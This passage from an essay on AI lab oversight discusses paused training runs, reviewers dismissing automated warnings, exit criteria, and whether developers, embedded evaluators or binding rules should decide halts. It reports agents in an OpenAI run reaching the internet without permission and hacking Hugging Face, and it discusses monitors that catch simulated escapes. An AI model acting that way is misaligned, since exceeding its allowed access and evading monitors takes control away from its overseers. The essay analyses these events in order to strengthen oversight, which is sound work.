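Bringing people back isn't enough by itself, as Anthropic found earlier in the year. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month. Its checks flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks, and it required every repaired task to pass a new review before returning to use. Yet human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the conditions for dismissing a warning. It would also help to include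 tasks with known faults among those reviewers check, to measure how often they dismiss correct warnings.

Neither company appears to have published a measured result that would let it relax the new controls. OpenAI restarts workloads individually, subject to conditions on their isolation, monitoring and review. On August 26, its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company gathered "more evidence of alignment", but it did not say how much would be enough. Anthropic set "strict exit criteria" for teams that it had moved to security work in the spring, but its post does not list them. These are conditions for resuming work. To decide when to reduce review after work resumes, a company would need to state, for example, how many simulated escapes its monitors must catch, and for how many months.

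### Who should set the limit

The best argument for leaving the decision to the developer is speed. The developer's staff know the systems, can see the data as they arrive, and can stop a run within minutes. They can also adjust a trigger that keeps raising false alarms. But delays hurt the developer, and it is judging whether its own work is safe enough to continue. On June 27, staff had the access and expertise to stop the run but let it continue.

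Outside evaluators who work inside the company have less to lose from a halt, and over months they can learn enough to recognise when something is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedding them. The main weakness is that the company can still decide what they examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse its incident, but only the events from July 7 to 13. That period excludes the team's observations in May and the decision on June 27 to let the run continue. Embedded evaluators should have broader access than this, but access doesn't give them the authority to stop anything.

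A binding rule commits a company to a halt before it knows how much the halt will set it back. Under the rule from Bodkin and colleagues, for example, a failed comprehension audit triggers a pause in releases. If such a rule applied to every company, it would also reduce the disadvantage of stopping while competitors continue. Anthropic makes a similar argument for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace.

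It is hard to choose a measure that tracks the danger. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who told a survey, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that worries people. A company could stay below a limit on known errors by searching less hard for them. Enforcing a halt is also uncertain. Under the audit proposal, the company's own engineering and research leaders enforce it while auditors monitor compliance. The company could still refuse to halt unless a regulator or a contract required it.

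The researcher's objection is much weaker for events that are serious and easy to recognise. An agent that reaches the internet without permission has crossed a clear boundary, so a rule could require the run to stop without anyone estimating an error rate. If OpenAI had applied such a rule in late May, the team that saw forbidden internet access would have had to halt the run and report it. Gradual declines in quality need more judgement, and outside evaluators could draw the random samples and measure the reviewers' catch rates so that the developer doesn't assess its own work. The developer should remain free to stop sooner than any rule requires, but restarting should need someone else's approval. Otherwise, a binding halt could end as soon as the developer's own staff decided they had fixed the problem, as they did before evaluations resumed on July 7.
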